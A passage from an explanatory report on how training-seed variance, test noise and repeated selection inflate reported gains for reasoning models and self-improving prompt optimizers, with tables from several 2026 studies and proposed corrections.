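|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
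| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR was clearly better than its starting model across benchmarks. The strong gains reported for the Open-RS models disappeared in the repeated tests. II-Thought and FastCuRL made modest gains, mainly on AIME 2024, that did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. STILL-3 and Light-R1 showed no significant improvement. Light-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.3% for its starting model.

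The evidence separates DeepScaleR from the other models less clearly than this verdict suggests. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the gains fall within the range of scores the starting model produced in single tests. That is a fair criticism of a paper that tested each model once, but an average of ten tests is about three times as precise as a single test. Using ten-test averages, FastCuRL leads the starting model by 3.7 standard errors on AIME 2024 and 2.3 on AIME 2025, DeepScaleR leads it by 3.2 and 3.8, and STILL-3 leads it by 2.6 on AIME 2024. With so many models and benchmarks, a few results of that size could be luck, though FastCuRL also gained 3 points on MATH-500.

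Reinforcement learning produced larger gains when it started from models that had not already learned to reason from worked solutions. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%, with standard deviations of half a point or less, so testing noise can't explain the gain. Its score rose from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the general model Qwen2.5-7B, gained about 16 points on both AIME competitions. It was the only model trained by reinforcement learning that consistently beat the developers' instruction-tuned version of its base model.

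Test settings moved scores as much as luck did. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, shifted average accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters shifted it by up to 8 points on AIME 2024. In an extreme case from Verma, a trained model led by 16.7 points when it always chose its most likely word but trailed by 23.6 with its longer thinking mode on. Repeating a test under one setting cannot reveal these effects, so two papers that each report careful averages may still disagree.

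### Training the same recipe again

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested one trained copy of each model. Their results show that DeepScaleR is better than its starting model, but not whether a second training run with a new seed would produce the same gain.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports one of the largest estimates of the spread between runs, but it concerns supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, not reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured by comparing single runs. One difference between recipes held up, a gain of 6.9 points estimated from 15 separately trained models.

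The low score came more from one bad run than from steady variation. That run omitted the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its logic score fell to 35.6% from about 55%. Other properties hardly changed between seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words.

Zheng and colleagues measured much less variation in reinforcement learning. They rewarded programs for passing tests and varied the maximum size of the test inputs. Smaller limits made the reward looser because slow programs could also pass. They trained models without tools on three of these rewards, using three seeds for each. After 6,000 steps, the spread in overall accuracy on a coding benchmark was half a point or less for the 32-billion-parameter models. For 7-billion-parameter models, it was about 0.7 to 1 point.

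The larger models reached almost the same accuracy with the loosest of the three rewards (61.7%) as with the strictest (61.6%), but they failed in different ways. On hard problems, models trained with the loose reward exceeded the time or memory limit 17.3% of the time, with a spread of 1.3 points, compared with 8.7% and a spread of 0.9 points for the strict reward. The strict reward led to more wrong answers and crashes (49.0%, compared with 37.5%), with a spread of up to 3.3 points. Accuracy can therefore be stable while behaviour varies more between runs, the reverse of the pattern in the Greek models.

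*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with a new method, VEPO, which gives extra weight to right answers that the policy rarely produces. Both methods were trained with the same three seeds at two model sizes. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each question, and each is followed by its spread.

| Model size | GRPO | VEPO | Gain with each seed |
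|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 48.4 ± 0.46 | 50.6 ± 0.60 | 2.1, 2.4, 2.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | 58.9 ± 0.44 | 61.1 ± 0.40 | 2.3, 2.4, 1.9 |

Every gain was about four times the spread, so three seeds were enough to show that VEPO did better in this setting. A consistent sign alone would have been weaker evidence, since one of two equally good methods would win on all three seeds a quarter of the time. Using the same seeds for both methods also seems to have helped. The gains for the smaller model had a standard deviation of 0.17 points, compared with the roughly 0.76 expected if the GRPO and VEPO runs had varied independently. Runs with the same seed apparently did well or badly together, though three pairs are too few to be sure.

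Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, report a less certain gain from Cue-GRPO, a method that gives more credit to right answers whose approach is rare within the group. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three seeds and sampled 256 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems. The score is the chance of solving a problem in at least one attempt, averaged over budgets of 64, 128 and 256 attempts.

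| Seed | Gain, up to 64 attempts | Gain, up to 128 attempts | Gain, up to 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.59 | +1.08 | +1.90 |
| 42 | +1.44 | +2.01 | +2.86 |
| 123 | −0.45 | −0.12 | +0.63 |

Cue-GRPO beat GRPO on all three seeds only at the largest budget. Its average gain there was 1.8 points, while the spread across seeds was 1.2 points for GRPO and 2.2 for Cue-GRPO. Cao and colleagues' main results use seed 42, which gave the highest score for both methods and the largest gain. The average gain on the other two seeds was 1.3 points, less than half as much. Cao and colleagues describe the benefit as most reliable at high budgets. Based on these figures, about six paired seeds would give a good chance of confirming it.

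A research team that reports only its best seed can show a gain even when its method is no better. The best of three runs of the same recipe scores, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the recipe's mean. That is 4.2 points if the standard deviation across runs is 5 points, and 0.4 points if it is half a point.

### Separating training noise from test noise

The measured spread between training runs includes test noise, because each trained model's score is itself noisy. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) separated test noise from differences between the trained agents, using a game small enough to train on a laptop. An agent moves around a grid of 49 squares, sees only a small area in front of it, and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. The study trained a neural network with memory and one without, using the same 30 seeds for each, and tested every agent on 64 maps. Each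 agent was then tested three more times with its weights fixed to measure how much its score changed between tests.

For s training runs, each tested r times on m fixed maps, the variance of the average score is

A ÷ s + B ÷ (s × m) + C ÷ (s × m × r)

A measures real differences between runs. B measures how much better particular runs do on particular maps than their overall quality would predict, and C measures the randomness of the agent's moves during a test. Testing the same agents more often reduces only C, while training more agents reduces all three.

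The network with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and the network without memory 58.9%, with spreads of 8.7 and 8.2 points. Test noise accounted for 16% of the variance between runs with memory, 37% without it, and 25% of the variance in the gap between the two networks. Most of the variation therefore came from training. With one test per agent, detecting a gap of 20 points takes 3 paired seeds, 10 points takes 11, and 5 points takes 43. For the 5-point gap, testing each agent three times still takes 36 paired seeds, and even perfect measurement of every agent would take about 32.

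These numbers apply to the 64 maps that both networks faced. Extending them to new maps adds uncertainty from the choice of maps. To estimate the average gap to within 5 points, Reveron-Fonseca needs 21 seeds for the fixed maps and 178 for new ones, so testing on more maps would improve precision with much less computation than adding seeds.

Repeated training runs can show that the gap between two recipes is far larger than the noise, but finding its cause takes further experiments. The network with memory won on 29 seeds and tied on one, yet memory of what it had seen was not the main reason. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memoryless network of the same size the number of steps elapsed, that network came within 3.3 points of the one with memory on new maps.

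### Yes-or-no verdicts

Converting a score into a pass/fail result discards information and can greatly increase the noise. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, defined as a success rate that stayed above a threshold, usually 75%, for two tests in a row. Test noise made up 76% of the variance in this pass/fail result. Repeating the tests on the same saved agents changed the result for 8 of the 30 agents with memory.

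Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for the same difference in final success. Testing each checkpoint three times reduces the 93 to 46, because testing is the main source of noise in the share of runs that acquire the task.

Developers also use verdicts to label training questions as easy or hard, and these labels can change research conclusions. Chen and colleagues had found questions on which small models hardly improved despite earning some rewards. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* with Qwen2.5-0.5B, five seeds and 1,023 mathematics questions. They counted a question as hard if the model got it right at most 10% of the time.

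With eight attempts, that means no right answers. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, and a model that solves it 20% of the time has a 17% chance. Many labels will therefore change in a second test of the same model.

Chakma and colleagues measured agreement between two sets of questions by dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. With 32 attempts per question, agreement was 0.80 between two tests of the same checkpoint and 0.75 between tests of models trained with different seeds. So retesting alone reproduced about 81% of the disagreement that seemed to come from training. With 8 to 16 attempts, agreement was 0.63 to 0.73, and they estimate that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts per question.

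Combining seeds didn't solve the problem. With a single seed, 145 to 150 questions counted as unlearnable. The original rule removed a question if any of the five runs had never earned a reward on it, which left 74 questions. Removing a question only if all five runs earned no reward left 228. Of the 218 questions the original rule removed, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test with 128 attempts.

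Learning really was slower on the original set of unlearnable questions, where rewards rose by about 4 points per 100 training steps, compared with 11 points for the questions Chen and colleagues had called learnable. Rewards still rose, though, so "unlearnable" is too strong. Unequal measurement also accounted for part of the earlier evidence about training updates, because hard questions supply fewer right answers from which to estimate an update. Updates for easy questions had seemed 2.3 times as similar to one another as those for unlearnable questions, but the ratio fell to 1.5 when Chakma and colleagues used equal numbers of right answers.

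### Why the measurements differ

Estimates of the spread between runs range from less than half a point to almost 9 points. The table lists each estimate with the kind of training and test that produced it.

| Source | Training | Test | Runs of each recipe | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveron-Fonseca | Reinforcement learning, small agents | 64 maps, one attempt | 30 | 8.2 to 8.7 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Supervised fine-tuning, 36 billion parameters | 1,000 questions, one answer | 3 | 4.4 |
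| Cao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 7 billion | 90 problems, 256 attempts | 3 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 7 billion | Coding problems, 10 attempts | 3 | About 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | Coding problems, 10 attempts | 3 | 0.5 or less |
| Fu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 1.5 and 7 billion | Six benchmarks, 32 attempts | 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

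Averaging explains some of the difference. If luck affected each of Fu and colleagues' six benchmarks independently, a spread of half a point in the average would correspond to about 1.2 points on a typical benchmark, close to the lower of Cao and colleagues' figures. Averaging many attempts per question also removes most of the noise from sampling answers. Testing each model once on a single 30-question competition will produce a much larger spread from the same training runs.

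However, the small size of the test explains little of the 4.4-point variation in the Greek experiment. The researchers estimated the sampling error for a test that size at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, which would account for about 15% of the variance they measured. Most of the variation must have come from training, especially from the run that often failed to give its answer in the requested form. Reinforcement learning may reduce such failures, since a verifier gives no reward when it can't find the answer. When the researchers later applied reinforcement learning to the Greek model, missing answer lines fell from 24% to 2.5%.

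Larger models may vary less between runs. Zheng and colleagues used similar methods at both sizes and found a smaller spread at 32 billion parameters. Size can't be the main factor across all the experiments, though, since the 36-billion-parameter Greek model varied far more than Fu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model. The starting point probably matters too, because agents in games usually begin with random weights, while every run of a language-model recipe begins with the same pretrained model.

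Final scores can vary widely between runs when training stops while the policy is still improving quickly. In Reveron-Fonseca's first experiment, training lasted 200,000 steps and the agents with memory typically learned the task after about 170,000, so small differences in when they learned it could produce large differences in the final score. In a second experiment with 300,000 steps, the average rose to 95.0%, and its confidence interval implies a spread of only about 3 points. Longer training may not be the only reason for the small spread, because Reveron-Fonseca also selected checkpoints by validation score and tested each agent four times per map, and scores near 100% have less room to vary.

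The estimates of spread are also uncertain. With three runs and normally distributed scores, the true spread could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one. The 4.4 points measured in the Greek experiment are compatible with a true spread of 2.3 to 27.7 points, and a measured half a point is compatible with 0.3 to 3.1, so the two ranges overlap. Fu and colleagues have four sets of three runs, which together narrow the range to between 0.3 and 0.9 points if the sets are independent. Their low figure is therefore fairly secure for their setup, but a single bad run could account for most of the Greek experiment's 4.4 points. Two more runs of the Greek recipe would lower the upper limit from about six times the measured spread to about three.

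## How much of a selected winner's lead survives on fresh data

The luck formula predicts that a selected winner will lose most of its lead on new questions whenever noise affects scores more than real differences do. Researchers can check this by scoring the winner again on questions that weren't used to select it. They have done this with saved checkpoints and, in more detail, with written instructions that a program selects by test score.

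### A search agent tested on more questions

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a text collection, and at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions from each of several datasets. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. When tested on 500 questions from each dataset, it scored 55.6% on TriviaQA, a drop of 11.1 points, and 35.0% on Natural Questions, a drop of 6.7 points.

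A score on 36 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, so the two drops are 1.3 and 0.8 standard errors. Picking the best of three to seven equally good checkpoints with independent errors would produce drops of that size. On the small test, the model had also scored higher than a published 7-billion-parameter agent, which scored 65.6% on TriviaQA, but on the larger test it was 10 points behind. Neighbouring checkpoints also changed rank, although the version of the recipe that scored best on the small test still scored best on the larger one.

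Selection may not explain the whole drop. Two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce with so many questions. Verma lists possible causes, including different questions, a different answer-matching program and a different state of the search index, but hasn't found the actual cause. A change in the testing setup can therefore shift a score about as much as going from 36 questions to 500 did.

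### Selected checkpoints compared with the last one

Chang and colleagues directly measured how much of the lead was lost, in supervised fine-tuning on worked examples instead of reinforcement learning. They studied 75 finished runs of models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints. For each run, they split the test questions in half 200 times, each time picking the most accurate checkpoint on one half and comparing it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves.

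The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half of the questions used for selection, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to +0.34). About 4% of the apparent lead survived, and even the top of the interval is only about a quarter of it. The lead shrank this much even though each half held between 250 and 2,000 questions.

In a second analysis of 60 runs on mathematics, the researchers selected checkpoints on separate validation questions and varied the number of questions. The table shows how the chosen checkpoint compared with the last one on independent test questions.

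| Selection rule | With 32 validation examples | With 305 to 313 | 95% interval for the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | −0.31 | +0.01 | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints | −0.14 | +0.15 | −0.08 to +0.37 |
| Lowest validation loss | −0.75 | −0.70 | −1.37 to −0.09 |

The second rule doesn't require an answer key. It finds the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints of a run, then keeps the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. Choosing by validation loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the reference solutions, worked worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

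More validation data improved selection, by 0.32 points for the accuracy rule, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.56. But the extra data only brought selection up to the level of always keeping the last checkpoint, which needs no validation questions. Comparing the accuracy rule only with validation loss would have shown an advantage of 0.71 points, but a developer could get nearly all of that by always keeping the last checkpoint.

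Chang and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, using a procedure fixed in advance. With 1,024 validation questions instead of 32, the accuracy rule did 0.87 points better and finished 0.09 points ahead of the last checkpoint (interval −0.06 to +0.22). The figures are averages, and results varied between setups. In the mathematical runs, the accuracy rule beat the last checkpoint in 9 of 19 combinations of model and training method and lost in the other 10.

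The last checkpoint may be an unusually good default in these runs. Their learning rate fell steadily during training, so the late updates were small and the model had time to stabilize. In reinforcement learning, the last checkpoint can be a poor choice. In one of Verma's runs, the reward kept climbing for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Peaks that mix luck with real decline

For reinforcement learning, *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* gives the closest comparison, in 24 groups of results covering three models, two subjects and four methods. Choosing the peak checkpoint separately for each benchmark scored nearly 2 points higher than using the checkpoint at a fixed point in training, and 0.52 points higher than using the single checkpoint with the best average. That single checkpoint therefore beat the fixed one by about 1.3 points.

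Luck could account for the selected checkpoint's entire lead. The researchers tested the mathematical models every 20 steps on three benchmarks and averaged the scores. Randomness in the sampled answers gives this average a standard error of up to about 1 point. If the standard error is 0.7 points, the best of 20 equally good checkpoints will typically score about 1.3 points above their average. But a run that really peaked and then declined could show the same gap, and the reported scores can't distinguish the two explanations because the researchers chose and reported each peak on the same validation data.

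Comparing scores at a fixed point in training, instead of at each version's peak, also removed one of the paper's leads. On mathematics with OLMo-3-7B, one version of the new method peaked at 23.3% and the other at 22.2%, but both scored 21.2% at the fixed point. Retesting the peak checkpoints on new questions would show how much of each drop came from a lucky peak score and how much from the model getting worse, but these runs saved only validation scores, not checkpoints.

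### Programs that rewrite their own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied repeated selection in more depth. Hu and Tang kept each model's weights fixed and selected the written instruction it receives before every question. Instructions take little compute to produce and test, so they could run hundreds of searches and check the results on 600 held-out questions per task.

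A search starts from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." It then repeats these steps for 20 generations:

1. A language model reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four questions that the current instruction got wrong.
2. It writes four new versions of the instruction.
3. The program scores all four on the selection set.
4. If the best of them beats the current instruction, it becomes the new current instruction.

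The selection set stayed the same throughout, so this was adaptive reuse with up to 80 candidates. The tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), identifying what a bank customer wants (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

Before the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests. They ran eight searches for each combination of task, model and selection-set size. The four failed questions used to write new instructions came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved only the scoring. The table shows averages in percentage points. The true gain is the final instruction's held-out improvement over the starting instruction.

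| Task and model size | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

In every row, inflation fell steeply as the number of items increased. The true gain rose clearly only on TREC, where there were better instructions to find. On Banking77, 16-item searches raised the score on those items by 12.5 points on average, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

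Most of the inflation appeared early. With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points over the first three generations, 11.8 over the next seven and 13.6 over the last ten. With 256 items, it ended at 1.7 points.

A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same pattern when the searches started from an already competent instruction. With 16 items, the searches appeared to gain 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. This evidence is weaker than the main study's because the researchers added half of these searches after seeing results from the first half.

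### How well the luck formula predicts the loss

Hu and Tang also checked the formula that gives the real share of a lead as the true variance divided by the total variance. In some searches, they recorded every candidate's held-out scores. They then picked each generation's best candidate on one subset of the questions and measured its lead over the generation's average on the rest. They did this for nine setups and subsets of 8 to 256 questions.

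The predicted real share of the lead differed from the measured one by 0.064 on average. When the researchers replaced the normal distribution with the actual spread of candidate quality, the difference fell to 0.034. Predictions based on the normal distribution were too high where a few rewrites were very bad, because those rewrites widened the spread without making the good ones easier to tell apart.

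With a 16-question test, between 1% and 51% of a winner's lead over its rivals was real, depending on how much the candidates' true scores differed in each setup. The true scores of the 7-billion-parameter model's rewrites had a standard deviation of about 7 points on TREC and 0.6 points on Banking77. Scores on a 16-question test have several points of noise, so the test can find some of the better rewrites on TREC but almost none on Banking77.

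The formula covers a winner's lead over its rivals. The winner's measured gain over the current instruction can be even more misleading, because most rewrites after the first generation did harm. Only 4% to 39% of them improved on the current instruction. A rewrite that lowers accuracy by 8 points, tested with a standard error of 8 points, has a 16% chance of looking better than the current instruction. When that happens, the program accepts the rewrite and records an average gain of about 4 points, even though accuracy has fallen by 8.

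To predict such errors, Hu and Tang added a prior for how good new rewrites usually are, based on earlier runs. For changes accepted in the first generation, the model predicted that 16-item scores would overstate the gain by 9.0 points on average, and the measured average was 9.1. The predictions were less accurate for individual setups. On Banking77, the model predicted 7.0 points, but the measured overstatement was 12.9, based on only four accepted changes.

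In later generations, the model predicted 9.7 points for changes that replaced an already selected instruction, but the measured figure was 5.2. This is probably because the current instruction had itself won partly by luck, so the next candidate had to be either really better or even luckier to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in.

Lock-in can protect a search from bad changes. In a small experiment on TREC with 64 items, drawing new selection questions in every generation removed the current instruction's lucky advantage. Over three searches, the program accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and the average true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. With only three searches of each kind, this result is suggestive at best, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which each fresh test gives a harmful rewrite another chance to score well by luck.

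### Two widely used optimizers

The same inflation appears in programs that other developers use to improve instructions. GEPA repeatedly rewrites an instruction after examining its failures, keeps a pool of promising versions, and returns the one with the highest validation score. MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions first, then searches among them. Hu and Tang ran each program five times per setting, with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions. The GEPA figures below come from searches limited to 2,250 test calls.

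| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Gain on the validation set | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

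GEPA's held-out gains on TREC were nearly the same with 16 validation items as with 256, although the validation scores alone made the 16-item run look far better. The larger set used up the budget faster, leaving GEPA with a pool of 9 instructions, compared with 91 for the small set. The larger set's more accurate scoring roughly offset its narrower search. MIPROv2 had the same number of trials with either set, and on TREC the larger set nearly doubled its true gain.

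For GEPA on TREC with 16 items, the formula for a single choice predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points, but the measured overstatement was 26.5. For MIPROv2, the formula predicted 9.0 points and the measured overstatement was 5.5. GEPA builds new candidates from old ones that did well on the same validation items, so its pool increasingly favors lucky candidates before the final choice. MIPROv2's candidates don't depend on validation scores. Many of them also tied for first place on the 16 items, and the formula doesn't account for ties.

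These figures concern the validation scores that a user of the program sees. They don't cast doubt on the gains published in the original GEPA paper, which tested its results on separate questions.

### Why stricter acceptance rules didn't help

Many accepted changes were harmful, so a stricter rule might help. Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with the greedy rule, which accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current instruction. The first required a statistically significant improvement. The second chose the best candidate on half the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third shrank each gain using a prior from earlier runs and accepted only positive adjusted gains. The table shows the true gain after complete searches with 16 items.

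| Task and model size | Greedy | Significance test | Confirmation on the other half | Shrinkage with a prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No rule beat the greedy one overall. Shrinkage ended 2.1 points behind it on average, with an interval from −4.3 to +0.1, and confirmation ended 1.6 points behind. Shrinkage did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single earlier run.

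With 16 questions, a candidate can pass the significance test only if it gets at least five more questions right than the current instruction, a lead of 31 percentage points. Across eight TREC searches with the smaller model, the test accepted two changes, while the greedy rule accepted 22. The test blocked nearly all the harmful rewrites, but also most of the first-generation rewrites that really helped.

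Shrinkage had looked better on isolated decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed single choices with 16 fresh questions each, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and shrinkage did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule. About 59% of the changes it accepted were still harmful, almost the same proportion as with the greedy rule. In a complete search, lock-in already makes the greedy rule cautious, so a stricter rule may help less.

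Requiring confirmation on a second half still left final scores 10 to 18 points too high, because the program reused that half in all 20 generations. The significance test reduced the inflation to between 0 and 9 points, but mostly by leaving the starting instruction in place.

### Correcting the reported gain

Scoring on fresh questions is the most direct way to correct an inflated score. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and the current one on an audit set of questions that the search never uses. The table compares the typical error (root-mean-square, in points) of several ways to estimate the gain.

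| Estimate of the gain | Extra test answers | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-set score | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Selection-set score with shrinkage | 0 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

An audit with 64 items removes the average bias and cuts the typical error of a 16-item search from 15.5 points to 5.7. It needs few extra answers because it tests only two instructions. Adding the same 64 items to the selection set would require up to 5,120 extra answers, since the program would have to test all 80 candidates on them.

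The audit is still imprecise, with a typical error nearly as large as the 6.2-point average true gain in the 16-item searches. Halving that error takes about four times as many questions. When the search used 256 selection items, its own score was more accurate than a 64-item audit, even though that score was still biased by 1.8 points. A developer who keeps searching until the audit looks good is using it as a second selection set.

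Shrinkage removed nearly all the average bias without requiring any new questions. It did not remove errors the candidates shared, so with 16 items, the estimates for individual setups still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate method called SIREN. It starts after a search has ended and needs a fixed shortlist of candidates and a separate pool of questions. SIREN then works as follows:

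1. It splits the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
2. It gives each candidate a weight based on its score in the scoring part, with higher scores earning more weight.
3. It uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the held-out part.
4. It repeats this for many splits and averages the results.

Each question can be used for both selection and evaluation, but never in the same split. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals become accurate as the pool grows, including for comparisons between search budgets. In their experiments with eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, correcting for selection could change whether a tuned prompt was judged better than the default.

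SIREN's estimate describes a selection rule more than the particular winner. The proof requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't directly cover picking the top scorer. The weights in the main experiments are very even, because each is proportional to e raised to the candidate's score on a scale from 0 to 1. If one candidate scores 70% and another 60%, they get weights of about 52% and 48%. The estimate is then close to the shortlist's average, and could be well below the true score of a much better winner.

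### Finding a better policy

None of these corrections improves the model or instruction that the developer keeps. To get a better one, the developer needs less noisy scores or a default that requires no selection.

Using more selection questions is the best-tested way to reduce noise, but the benefit depends on how much the candidates differ. In Hu and Tang's main study, going from 16 to 256 questions increased the smaller model's true gain on TREC by 10.5 points. Among Chang and colleagues' checkpoints, roughly ten times as much validation data added a third of a point. Extra questions also use up calls that could go to testing more candidates, and with a fixed number of calls, GEPA did about as well when it used them that way.

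Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints requires no extra testing if the developer has already tested them all. In the earlier example of 20 checkpoints with a true spread of 1 point and 3 points of noise, selection gained 0.59 points. Averaging each score with those of its two neighbours cuts independent noise to 1.7 points and could raise the gain to at most about 0.9, since overlapping averages leave fewer distinct candidates and flatten any real peak. *Signal and Noise* found that averaging over checkpoints consistently improved comparisons between models, although it studied general training on text instead of reinforcement learning.

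*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* selects checkpoints using rewards already produced during training. It finds the questions on which the model is most uncertain and prefers checkpoints from the stretch of training with the highest average reward on them. These hard questions can distinguish good checkpoints more clearly than easy ones. The paper reports better results than keeping the last checkpoint, across three models and three datasets. However, any exploitable errors in the training verifier also affect the selection.

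A developer can also decide in advance which checkpoint to keep. In Chang and colleagues' runs, always keeping the last checkpoint performed as well as selecting one with about 300 validation examples, but this is riskier in reinforcement learning, where performance may deteriorate during a run.

A compromise is to keep the last checkpoint unless an earlier one is clearly better on the same questions. If two checkpoints differ on 10% of 300 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. Requiring a lead of two standard errors, or about 3.7 points, would detect a serious decline in the last checkpoint and ignore most leads that are due to luck. The threshold should be somewhat higher when there are many earlier checkpoints to compare. The rule would sacrifice little accuracy where late checkpoints differ by a fraction of a point. It would sacrifice more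 at the start of a search like Hu and Tang's on TREC, where the first change is usually a large and real improvement.
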